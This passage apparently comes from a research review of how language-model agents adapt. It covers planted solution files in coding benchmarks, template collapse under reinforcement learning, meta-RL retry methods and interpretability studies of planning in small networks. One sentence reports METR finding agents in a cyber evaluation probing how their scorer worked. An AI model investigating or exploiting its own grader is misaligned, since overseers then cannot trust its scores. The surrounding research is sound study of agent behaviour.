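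Command A here is a version of Cohere's reasoning model that the researchers had fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to send a message to friends and roommates who had no account with a payment app. It read the help text and listed the available apps in its reasoning. The word "solution" appeared in that list between the notes app and an app for splitting bills. The model then opened the help page for the phone app and continued the task.

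Engländer and colleagues say that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is true of all three models on SWE-bench and AppWorld, but only of gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 and Command A used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they found it.

The solution also raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench by less than one might expect, from 44.5% to 55.9%. If the 37.1% of runs that used the file had all succeeded, and the rest had succeeded at the usual 44.5% rate, the total would have been about 65% (0.371 + 0.629 × 0.445). Some agents may have opened the file and still failed, or they may have opened it mostly on tasks they could have solved anyway.

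### Did the agents avoid the answer on purpose?

An agent might leave such a file alone because it suspects a trap or considers using the file cheating. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 in the three turns after each discovery, for all runs where the agent didn't use the solution. It classified no run as one where the agent avoided the solution out of suspicion. In at most 4.9% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent said it preferred to solve the task independently. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found the supporting quotations correct.

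In most of these runs, including more than 96% of each model's SWE-bench runs, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b failed to mention it in only 50% of cases, and in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution but didn't plan to look at it. The claim in the paper's discussion that agents proceed as if the observation never happened is therefore too strong. A model's written reasoning may also leave out things that affected its choice.

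The solution file's name made little difference to how often agents used it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a solution called `README.md` about as often as one called `solution.sh` (37.5% against 37.1%). If the agents had been avoiding anything labelled as an answer, they should have used the readme more often, since a readme is an ordinary file to open. On SWE-bench, naming the file in capital letters with an instruction to read it first didn't help either.

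The model gpt-oss-120b could follow the solution but often didn't consider it without a prompt. In one test, the model received a message when it first found the file, asking whether any of its observations might be relevant. This raised the share of runs that used the file from 37.1% to 53.3%. When the model was instructed to find and run the file, 95% of runs used it and 81.7% succeeded.

### What makes an agent look

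On Terminal-Bench, the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had found rose with reasoning effort, from 18% at low to 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, the share stayed near zero at every effort level.

Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt, the model used the solution in 23.1% of all Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and a further instruction to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37.1%. The same instructions raised the model's success rate on the original benchmark, without planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. The 37.1% in the table therefore comes from the best of the prompts tested.

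By contrast, changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, had almost no effect. Engländer and colleagues tried five settings between 0 and 1. This fits the example of the four repair procedures, where choosing a procedure at random added variety but did not make the repair depend on the bug.

Adding a dedicated file editor to the basic command line made agents on SWE-bench less likely to use the planted solution in all four combinations of model and scaffold tested. With gpt-oss-120b in SWE-agent, use fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. Agents that did use the solution turned to it at about the same point with or without the editor, so the editor doesn't seem merely to delay the discovery. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing, as they have learned to do, and spend less time examining their surroundings.

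But the editor also improved the success rate in all four cases, so the set-up with less curiosity solved more tasks. Engländer and colleagues write that optimising for curiosity consistently improves performance on the original benchmarks, which is true of their prompts but not of their tools. A learned habit can make an agent less responsive to surprises and still help it fix more ordinary bugs.

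### Narrow training

Engländer and colleagues also fine-tuned Command A on different sets of tasks, using about 20,000 turns for each. One version trained only on AppWorld tasks, and another on the broader range of tasks in Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld with planted solutions, the AppWorld-trained model solved 44.2% of tasks per attempt and the Terminal-Bench-trained model solved 34.5%. But given ten attempts, the Terminal-Bench-trained model solved slightly more tasks at least once (69% against about 66%). It also used the planted solution more often, in 6.3% of runs against 3.7%. The researchers conclude that narrow training reduces both curiosity and the variety of approaches a model tries.

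On Terminal-Bench, the specialist again used the solution less often than the other model (40.8% of runs against 50.3%), but it also found the solution less often (about 65% against 80%). Among runs that found it, both models used it about 63% of the time. The narrow training made the agent less likely to find the file but had no visible effect on what it did afterwards. On AppWorld, both models nearly always found the solution, but they differed in how often they followed it up.

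These comparisons are between fine-tuned models, with no results for Command A before fine-tuning, so they can't show whether narrow training made the model less curious or broad training made it more curious. The training also consisted of imitating successful runs, so we can't infer what reinforcement learning would do.

Engländer and colleagues offer an explanation that might apply to both. A model learns by imitating successful runs, in which tool outputs nearly always fit the plan. It therefore learns to look for specific information and act on it when it arrives, but gets little practice with information it wasn't looking for. The researchers tried three ways to provide that practice: selecting runs with curious first steps, removing and restoring files partway through a run, and inserting turns that forced the agent to recover from a disturbance. None of these increased the use of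 planted solutions.

### What a planted answer can show

The paper concludes that current agents use their environment to fetch information they expect, not to revise their strategy. It even describes them as open-loop systems, which means that they don't adjust to feedback. That description can't be literally true, because the agents couldn't have known about `solution.sh` in advance. Any agent that opened the file because it had seen it was responding to something unexpected.

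A planted answer is also unusual, because real repositories rarely contain a finished solution to the issue at hand, and a file with that name could be left over from something else. Suppose reading and running the file would raise the chance of success from 44.5% to 81.7% if it is genuine and have no effect otherwise. Under the length penalty that Golubev and colleagues used, an extra step can subtract 1/30 of a point. Looking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the file is genuine is at least about 9% (0.033/0.372). An agent trained on ordinary repositories might reasonably put that chance lower.

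Following up a surprise can also waste time. In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers encrypted the solution and left a hint about how to decrypt it. The success rate of gpt-oss-120b fell to 37.9%, below its 44.5% with no planted solution.

This defence is weak for AppWorld, where agents ignored the solution most often even though the help text describes exactly what the command does and trying it takes a single step. The experiment therefore shows a serious weakness in how these models handle information they did not ask for. It doesn't test how they handle information they did ask for, such as a traceback or a failed test, which matters in almost every bug fix. An agent could use that information well and still have this weakness.

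The choice of models also limits the conclusion. gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and Command A are not the strongest models of late 2026, and the large effect of reasoning effort suggests that stronger models could give a different result.

### Newer models

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) provides some evidence on newer coding models. It gives agents small repositories whose documentation contradicts something the user insists on. An agent that never reads the documentation, or that doesn't let it affect its answer, will go along with the user. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of their replies, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did in six replies each. When Gemini ran in Google's own scaffold instead of an independent one, it did so in only three of six.

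Six replies is a very small sample, and an agent that stays silent may have noticed the contradiction and deferred to the user. The test therefore gives better evidence that an agent responded to the documentation than that it failed to. Still, the contrast between models makes it hard to give one answer for coding agents in general.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) improves on the design by using pairs of tasks, one with a problem and one without, to show whether a behaviour occurs only in response to the problem or happens anyway. In one pair, the problem is a test that fails temporarily, and in another, it is a conflict between the tests and the instructions. The paper uses these pairs to identify which model is behind an agent, but they would work just as well for studying adaptation.

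An agent can also change course when a user asks for a concrete example. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol listed several problems that a program might have on Windows and proposed repairs. A simulated user asked for one path that failed and the output it should have produced. The agent then traced how a check written for forward slashes missed a Windows path with backslashes, exposing the user's name. It then checked a similar folder name that should not match and a Unix path that had to keep working. This is a selected example, and the user's request played the same role as the reminder in the experiment by Engländer and colleagues.

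Some agents investigate without being asked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to act mainly out of a wish to understand how their scorer worked.

The largest recent change is on a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees coloured grids and a list of possible inputs, but isn't told what the objects are, what the inputs do or how to complete a level (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). In one game, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A fixed sequence of moves is of little use because the player has to find out the rules and then act on them.

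When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold. The score for each completed level depends on the square of the player's efficiency compared with a human baseline. A player that completes every level but needs ten times as many actions as the baseline scores (1/10)² = 1%. The score of 0.50% therefore doesn't mean models discovered nothing in March. If GPT-6 Astra completed every level with the same efficiency, 62.7% would mean it needed about 1.26 times as many actions as the human baseline.

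A score like this would be very hard to get without responding to what happens in the game, so it contradicts any general claim that language-model agents only run through memorised steps. It is compatible with the results of Engländer and colleagues, who tested other models on other tasks. In a game without instructions, the agent also knows that it has to work out the rules, while nothing in an ordinary bug report suggests that the answer might be in the working directory.

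The score doesn't show how much the agent learns in the strong sense. It combines the actions spent on discovering the rules with those spent on applying them, and a model may recognise rules from other games. *DiG-bench* (2026) partly separates these factors by having models play games with and without being told the rules. An agent that does well only when given the rules has trouble discovering them. If it does equally well without them, it either worked them out or already knew similar rules.

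## Does reinforcement learning make language-model agents more adaptive or more uniform?

Engländer and colleagues studied imitation, but finding out what reinforcement learning does to an agent requires following a model while it trains. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models in *RAGEN-2* and found that a model's reasoning can become more similar across tasks while its success rate still looks good. Other groups also rewarded agents for finding information in one attempt and using it in the next, and these agents improved much more from attempt to attempt. Most of these experiments use games and other small tasks, so they provide limited evidence about coding agents.

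### Reasoning that would fit any task

Wang and colleagues mainly trained a model with 3 billion parameters, using four reinforcement learning algorithms, for up to 400 rounds. In each round, the model made 16 attempts at each of eight tasks. The seven environments were:

- Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back
- FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes in it
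- MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems
- Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number
- SearchQA, where the model answers questions with the help of a search tool
- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- DeepCoder, a set of programming problems

The model writes out some reasoning before each action. Let X be everything in its context at that point and Z the reasoning it then writes, not including the action. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

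H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z given X)

This rearranges the identity used earlier for repair procedures. H(Z given X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the model faces the same situation repeatedly, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation. The entropy that developers usually monitor during training corresponds to H(Z given X), which can stay high while I(X; Z) falls to zero. The model then has many ways to phrase a plan that would fit any task. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

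Researchers can't calculate I(X; Z), the mutual information between situation and reasoning, exactly for long texts, so they estimate it with a matching test. The model computes how likely it would be to write each of several tasks' reasoning texts in each task's situation. A text counts as a match if it is most likely in the situation it came from. "The box is left of the target, so I push right" fits only some boards, while "I should plan ahead and avoid traps" fits them all. If all the reasoning is generic, the match rate falls to chance, which is 1 in 8 for eight tasks.

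In ordinary training, the match rate fell before the success rate did while entropy stayed high, so a developer watching only rewards and entropy would have had no warning. Across runs with different settings, the best estimate of I(X; Z) had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The 0.39 correlation is modest, though, and some runs with generic reasoning did well.

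### Why training might cause this

Each update to the weights combines two influences. One comes from comparing the rewards of different attempts at the same task. The other comes from regularization, which here means a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied output. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the first influence:

size of the task gradient ≤ C × √(variance of the reward on that task)

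where C depends on the model and the task. If a task is scored pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Its square root is 0.5 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. The researchers sorted tasks by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with the variance while the regularization gradient stayed the same. They conclude that when attempts at a task all earn similar rewards, regularization dominates the update, and many such updates erase the differences between the model's responses to different tasks.

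The paper tests this on Sokoban by ranking the tasks by reward variance and training a separate model on each quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the estimates of the mutual information I(X; Z) were 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. The paper describes both as falling steadily, but the success rate did not fall from the third quarter to the last.

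The experiment is good evidence that low reward variance does harm, but weaker evidence that regularization causes the harm. With or without regularization, a model can learn little from tasks where every attempt scores the same. The penalty also compares the model with what the original model would write in the same situation, so it should tend to preserve the original's dependence on the situation. Wang and colleagues show that a model close enough to the original must have similar mutual information, though they note that the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. When they varied the strength of the penalty and the bonus, the entropy changed more than I(X; Z) did.

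### Training on the tasks that distinguish attempts

Their remedy is to leave out tasks with little reward variance. In each round, they rank the tasks by variance and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. Suppose a model solves eight coding tasks with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 30%, 10%, 5%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The variances are 0.25, 0.25, 0.21, 0.09, 0.05 and three zeros, which add up to 0.85, so the cutoff is about 0.77. The first three tasks add up to 0.71 and the first four to 0.80, so training uses those four. On Sokoban, the filter kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight.

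The best success rates during training with PPO, a standard algorithm, were:

| Task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| FrozenLake | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Countdown | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The average also rose in the ten other combinations of model, algorithm and type of input, although eight of the comparison's 40 individual results fell by up to 3 points. The size of the gain is uncertain. In another comparison on Sokoban, the same model scored 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it.

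The filter seems to improve training, but perhaps not by making the reasoning more specific. One variant kept every task and discarded the attempts with middling rewards. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while estimated I(X; Z) fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In a separate set of runs, the most successful version had a 45% success rate and a 36% match rate, compared with 17% and 54% without a filter. Filtering by reasoning length produced a 16% success rate and a 91% match rate.

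Reward variance is also a poor guide when rewards depend mostly on luck. On FrozenLake, the filter's advantage disappeared when 80% or more of the movement was random. Coding tests that fail unpredictably could cause the same problem, because rewards would vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

### Uniform reasoning and uniform behaviour

Template collapse concerns what a model writes before it acts, and its actions can still be specific to the task. A coding agent might begin every bug fix with "I'll run the tests and fix whatever fails" and then follow each traceback to a different file. Another might restate each issue in detail and then edit the first file it opened. The first agent would count as collapsed by this measure and the second as healthy, because the second agent's reasoning is easy to match to the issue, although only the first agent uses its test results.

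At its best, the unfiltered model solved 97.9% of the Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle needs an expression made from its own numbers, so the model's answers must have depended on the input. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning became shorter during training in eight environments. They treat this as a sign of collapse, but reasoning may also get shorter because the model has mastered the task.

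The study's only programming environment is DeepCoder, where the model writes a complete program in a single turn, with no repository to explore or test output to read. The abstract lists code among the areas where filtering helps, but the comparison across models and algorithms covers only the four tasks in the table. Template collapse is therefore a risk to check for in coding agents, and measuring entropy alone would not detect it.

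### Paying for the next attempt

Ordinary training can reward exploration that helps before the episode ends, such as running the tests before writing a patch, but not exploration that helps only in the next attempt.

Suppose a coding agent gets two attempts at a bug, and neither is long enough to both trace the cause and write the patch. If it guesses at a patch, it succeeds 30% of the time on either attempt. If it spends the first attempt tracing the cause and leaves a note, it fails that attempt but succeeds on the second 90% of the time.

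If the objective scores each episode separately, guessing on the first attempt has a value of 0.3 and investigating has a value of 0. Training will therefore make investigation less likely, however useful the note would have been.

Now let the first attempt also earn credit for the second, at a discount of 0.6. The agent makes the second attempt only if the first fails, so the values are

guess: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.43

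investigate: 0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

and training favours investigation. The discount matters, because below about 0.43 guessing would again be better.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters in this way. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three episodes at the same task, each from the same starting state, and stops when one succeeds. The return for an action at step t of episode n is

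G(n, t) = g(n, t) + γ g(n+1, 0) + γ² g(n+2, 0) + …

where g(n, t) is the reward from that step to the end of the episode, g(n+1, 0) is the reward for the whole of the next episode, and γ is the discount between episodes, normally 0.6. In effect, this applies the idea that Duan and colleagues used with mazes to a language model, with text in place of the network's activations as the memory.

After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan. The next prompt includes this reflection and the record of the earlier attempt. Training also rewards the reflection based on the result of the next episode, so the model learns both to write useful reflections and to use them.

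### What the cross-episode objective changed

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with prompting and with four ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on Sokoban, MineSweeper and Webshop. Ordinary training and LaMer used the same number of episodes per update, 24 for each task. Ordinary training made 24 independent attempts, while LaMer made eight series of up to three. The table gives success rates for LaMer and for the strongest ordinary algorithm:

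| Training and attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary, within three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| Ordinary, within three attempts, with notes and records | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

The paper's headline gains are 11, 19 and 14 points over ordinary training without memory (the abstract lists the last two under the wrong environments). The third row is a fairer comparison because those agents could also use their earlier attempts. LaMer still leads them by 8, 14 and 15 points.

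LaMer does worse than ordinary training on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop, as expected of an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. In MineSweeper, clicking on a mine ends the game, but the next game starts from the same state, so the agent knows one square to avoid. Results on MineSweeper were better with a higher discount factor of about 0.9, which gives later attempts more weight.

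The ability to benefit from reflection seems to come from the training. The untrained model solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when prompted to reflect between them, about the same as without reflection (12.9%). With notes, agents trained in the ordinary way scored a few points higher on Sokoban and MineSweeper and about one point lower on Webshop, so ordinary training did little to develop the ability to use notes.

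Ordinary training also made the agent's action sequences less varied than the original model's, and LaMer preserved more of the variety. As with the entropy of repair procedures, variety doesn't by itself show adaptation, because the original model was the most varied and by far the least successful.

The reflections contained most of the useful information. With only reflections in memory, LaMer solved 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8% of tasks in the three environments, slightly more than with both reflections and full records. With only the records, it solved 34.8%, 69.5% and 89.3%. However, the reflections are not always sound. One published example from MineSweeper recommends a square because it is not next to any revealed square, but then mentions a revealed square next to it.

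### A new task instead of another try

LaMer retries one task, but a developer usually wants an agent that does better on the next task in the same project. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on series of different tasks that share an environment. After each task, the model updates a short text called a hint, which goes into the prompt for the next task. The return for each step is the average reward of the current task and all later ones, so training rewards hints that help with future tasks.

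One of their environments, FrozenLake-Obscure, isolates a hidden instance variable. The agent moves with the letters A, B, C and D, and each new environment randomly assigns these to the four directions in one of 24 ways. An agent that starts next to three holes will fall into one on its first move 75% of the time, however capable it is. Once it has worked out which letter is which direction, it can write the mapping in the hint and use it in every later task.

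Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first grid-crossing task in a series and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the two therefore grew from 10 to 31 percentage points. The wider gap is better evidence of learned adaptation than a higher overall score, because a model that had only become better at crossing grids should improve about equally on both tasks.

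Chen and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on three simulated science and engineering problems: inferring an equation from data, controlling a system with unknown parameters, and finding low-penalty paths across a grid where the penalties are hidden. On the grid, the original model did worse on later tasks than on the first, so its notes and the partly revealed map seem to have hurt its performance. After training, it did better on later tasks and came close to Qwen3.8-Max, a frontier model, in all three domains. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-Max at low reasoning effort, so this does not compare the models at their best.

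### Learning the instructions for learning

An agent can also become better at retrying without any change to its weights. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to act and another to rewrite the first model's instructions after each attempt. It optimises the prompt that tells the second model how to rewrite them. The method generates a new version of this prompt based on a series of attempts, and keeps the new version if it leads to more improvement on validation tasks than the old one. This is a search over text rather than reinforcement learning, but it has the same aim as the cross-episode objective.

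The score gives more weight to later attempts. With three attempts, success on only the last earns 3/(1 + 2 + 3) = 0.5, while success on only the first earns 1/6. On kinds of tasks not used in the search, the learned prompt beat the best alternative by 27% on text adventure games, 5% on websites and 11% on customer service. On the games, it scored 0.414, compared with 0.286 for the same system with an unoptimised prompt.

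Lou and colleagues also trained the rewriting model's weights by reinforcement learning. With a small model in that role, the score on held-out games was 0.168 before training, 0.174 after reinforcement learning and 0.232 with a learned prompt. The prompt search used 350 attempts, while reinforcement learning used 1,920. This is only one training set-up, but most of what the system needed to learn in it could fit in a few pages of instructions.

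### New abilities or a better way to retry?

The three methods store what they learn in different places:

| Method | What training improves | What carries information between attempts or tasks | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer (Jiang and colleagues) | Weights that act and write reflections | Reflections and records of attempts | New kinds of household chores |
| Connect the Dots (Chen and colleagues) | Weights that act and write hints | A hint in the prompt | A recipe game and simulated terminal tasks |
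| META-TTL (Lou and colleagues) | A prompt, with all weights frozen | Rewritten instructions for the acting model | New games, websites and a service domain |

All three produce inner learning in the weak sense. If they had also produced a general ability to learn, that ability should appear in domains where the training tasks give little direct help.

LaMer was tested on held-out chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house. Training covered four kinds of chores, including heating an object and putting it somewhere. On the new chore of cooling an object and putting it somewhere, the model trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. On new chores with two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. These are large gains, but the new chores closely resemble the old ones. The results also don't separate first attempts from later ones, so the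 gains could come from greater skill at the chores as well as from better learning from earlier attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested whether training carries over to less similar tasks. After training only on FrozenLake-Obscure, their smaller model also improved in a game about discovering which elements combine to make others, and in a simulated computer terminal. In the terminal, the model's scores rose, but it did no better on later tasks in a series than on earlier ones, so it wasn't benefiting from what it had found out. They think this is because those tasks had little in common. When the model repeated one terminal task, its later attempts did improve.

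Lou and colleagues' system stores what it learns as prompts, so what transferred can be read directly. The prompts instruct the rewriting model to keep the best run so far, change one thing at a time, and check whether the agent followed the previous advice before concluding that the advice was at fault. The prompt for text adventures also explains how to interpret those games' error messages. These instructions for reflecting and retrying helped with games the search had never used.

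On this evidence, training mainly produces a better routine for trying, taking notes and trying again. That routine can itself be a way of learning, since an agent that follows it picks up recipes or button assignments that training could not have supplied. But these are new values of familiar kinds of facts, and a language model can already write down a recipe. The results therefore look more like task location, supported by good notes, than task learning. A task with an invented notation would be a stronger test, and the evidence for task learning would be stronger still if the trained model improved faster than the original over a series of tasks.

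Chen and colleagues leave open whether training in games would help a coding agent maintain a repository over a long period, but the objective would carry over easily. In the earlier example with three conventions for signaling errors, an agent that remembers which conventions passed averages 8/3 successes on the last three of its four tasks. If the agent writes a note on the result of the first task and keeps it up to date, its average reward on those three tasks is therefore 0.89, compared with 0.33 without notes.

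The choice of tasks would matter as much as the objective. For example, an agent hardly needs notes in a repository that has a contributor guide. Chen and colleagues warn that when an agent can solve each task from scratch, their method may revert to ordinary training on one task at a time.

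## Can one see inside a model whether it learns, searches or follows a rule?

Anyone can read the instructions that Lou and colleagues' system writes for itself, but most of what an agent learns through reinforcement learning is stored in its weights. Researchers can record the activations a network computes, look for particular quantities in them, and change them to see the effect. These methods can distinguish policies that behave alike. They have produced good evidence of belief-tracking and planning in small networks, but much less evidence about coding agents.

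### What to look for

In the earlier case, the agent gets two tracebacks with the same cause, one ending in the renaming helper and the other in the loading function. Together, the tracebacks make a fault in the helper slightly more likely than not, whichever came first.

An agent that follows a rule about the latest traceback only needs to represent that traceback, so its internal state should depend on the order in which two tracebacks arrive. An agent that learns by updating a belief needs to represent a summary of both tracebacks, which should be the same in either order. An agent that searches needs to represent at least two possible patches and predict what each would do, and its choice should depend on how those predictions compare.

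These descriptions can overlap. A model that searches may use a belief to make its predictions, and one that tracks a belief may look up its action in a table, as the network in the two-step task might have done.

Researchers often look for such quantities by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts a quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can predict, in new episodes, the probability that the helper has a fault, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the activations. If removing the information changes the network's behaviour, the network was probably relying on it. If inserting a different value changes the behaviour in the way they would expect from that value, they have better evidence that they interpreted the information correctly.

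### Networks that track a belief

According to the theory of Ortega and colleagues, a network trained on many related tasks should come to hold the sufficient statistics in its memory. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this with recurrent networks on 14 tasks whose best policy could be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin of unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandit problems. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

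Mikulik and colleagues then compared how the two work inside. They treated each as a state machine, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and the new input. One machine simulates another if the other's states can be consistently translated into its own so that the outputs agree at every step. They trained a translator on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500.

For the coin, the Bayesian agent needs only the counts of heads and tails, while the network's memory contains 64 numbers. When the researchers translated the network's memory into the Bayesian agent's state, that agent gave nearly the same outputs as the network. Translating the Bayesian agent's state into the network's memory was less accurate on some tasks. The researchers suspect that the networks store more information than the tasks require. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads, tails,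 heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network may be in two different states because it stores some of the order of the flips as well as the counts.

In the bandit tasks, however, the states of untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because a large random network gives almost every history its own state, so a flexible translator can compute the counts from that state. A match between states therefore proves little unless the outputs match too. This result is also a reason to use simple probes and to test them on untrained networks.

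In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in six open language models. They generated long sequences from an alphabet of two or three letters, using hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. A belief here is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. They designed 30 of the 40 hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training.

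The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from positions well after that, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The probes failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs or replaced them with random ones.

For a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an approximation that uses only the last three to five letters, so its predictions alone don't show that it does more than follow a rule about recent letters. When Balcells and colleagues patched or steered the part of the activations that the probes had identified, predictions remained about as good as in the unaltered model, but when they inserted an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse. These interventions suggest that the models use the belief, and the models had to infer the process behind it from the context. This is closer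 to the strong sense of inner learning than the bandit results are, though it concerns streams of letters and not software.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

An agent can track a belief without considering its future actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result to guide its actions. Their network is recurrent and performs three rounds of computation before each move, but it has no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

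The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both predictions could also be "never". Each probe used only the square's 32 activations in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

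The routes also changed as the network computed, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some published examples, the network begins with a short route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

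To test whether these plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered its activations to represent "never" on the short route and a first step along the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made alterations of similar size with random probes.

| Layer altered | Agent walks the long route | Same, random probe | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random probe |
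|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the plans influence the moves. During training, they also developed at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. A process that only extends routes and drops blocked ones might produce similar examples, and the interventions don't show whether or how the network scores alternatives.

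### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that normally uses it. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, since these are more likely to require looking ahead.

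Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its activations for one square, and inserted them while the network processed the original board. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Patching it in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 less obviously relevant squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

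Jenner and colleagues say they studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which one might call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) provides some evidence that the network considers several lines, and finds that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

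Even a network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles it calls forgotten, to test whether look-ahead fails on them or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors (preferences acquired in training) override look-ahead. If so, a network that makes a wrong move may still have looked ahead.

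### Learning signals in language models

Reinforcement learning algorithms often update their estimates with the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action taken)

where γ is a discount. Suppose a player values going left at 5. It goes left, gets no reward yet, and arrives somewhere with a best action worth 8. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. A learner that corrects half of each error would raise its value for going left to 6.1.

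Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this quantity in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple game 100 times, with 30 episodes per game. In each episode it made two choices, then received a reward. It often found the best choices, and a temporal-difference algorithm described its play better than an algorithm that used only immediate reward or one that repeated earlier actions.

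The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few active features. The feature that best matched the error had a 0.58 correlation with it, which accounts for about a third of the variance. Switching off this feature made the model play worse and less like the algorithm. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer least correlated with the error, which did not make the model's play less like the algorithm.

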